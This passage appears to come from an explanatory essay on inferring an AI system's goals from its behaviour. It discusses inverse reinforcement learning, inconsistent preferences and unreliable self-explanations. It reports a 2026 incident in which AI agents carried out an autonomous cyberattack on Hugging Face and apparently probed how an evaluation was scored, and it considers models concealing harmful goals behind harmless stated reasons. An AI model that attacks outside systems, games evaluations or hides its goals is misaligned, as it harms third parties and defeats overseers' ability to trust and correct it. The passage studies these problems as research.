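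An AI system may also have no stable goal. IRL returns a reward for any set of choices, including inconsistent ones. Suppose a model prefers cautious answers 90 per cent of the time in medical conversations and 10 per cent of the time in casual ones. An observer who pools 50 comparisons of each kind, with α at 1 and a standard bell-curve prior, infers a weight on caution of 0, give or take 0.2. If the model preferred caution 90 per cent of the time everywhere, the observer would infer a weight of about 2.0, give or take 0.3. The observer is thus slightly more certain about the inconsistent model, and wrongly concludes that it is indifferent to caution. The learner made a similar mistake about the person in the hall when it ignored whether she had coffee and inferred that she was indifferent between left and right.

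Fitting the two kinds of conversation separately would reveal the difference, but only if the observer thinks to separate them. A reward that depends on the context may then predict the model's behaviour well. But if each new context needs a new reward, the word "goal" adds little to a description of what the model does.

Even investigators with detailed records can disagree about motive. OpenAI first said that its agents in a July 2026 security incident were seeking solutions to an evaluation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026). In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

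Asking the system for its reasons provides more evidence, but its answer is also behaviour shaped by training. The answer can be false without any intent to deceive, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its action. Suppose a system with a harmless goal would give a harmless reason 95 per cent of the time, and a system hiding a harmful goal would give one 90 per cent of the time. Hearing a harmless reason then multiplies the odds that the goal is harmless by only 1.06.

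An observer can learn more by changing the situation so that the stated reason and other explanations predict different actions. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent acts optimally and keeps the same goal in every new environment. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models. Less ambitious experiments can still rule out particular explanations. If a model says it adds long caveats because the topic is dangerous, an observer can ask it about something harmless, such as how to boil an egg. If the caveats remain, danger cannot be the whole reason. If they disappear, the result fits the model's explanation, but it also fits any other goal that would lead the model to answer simple questions briefly.
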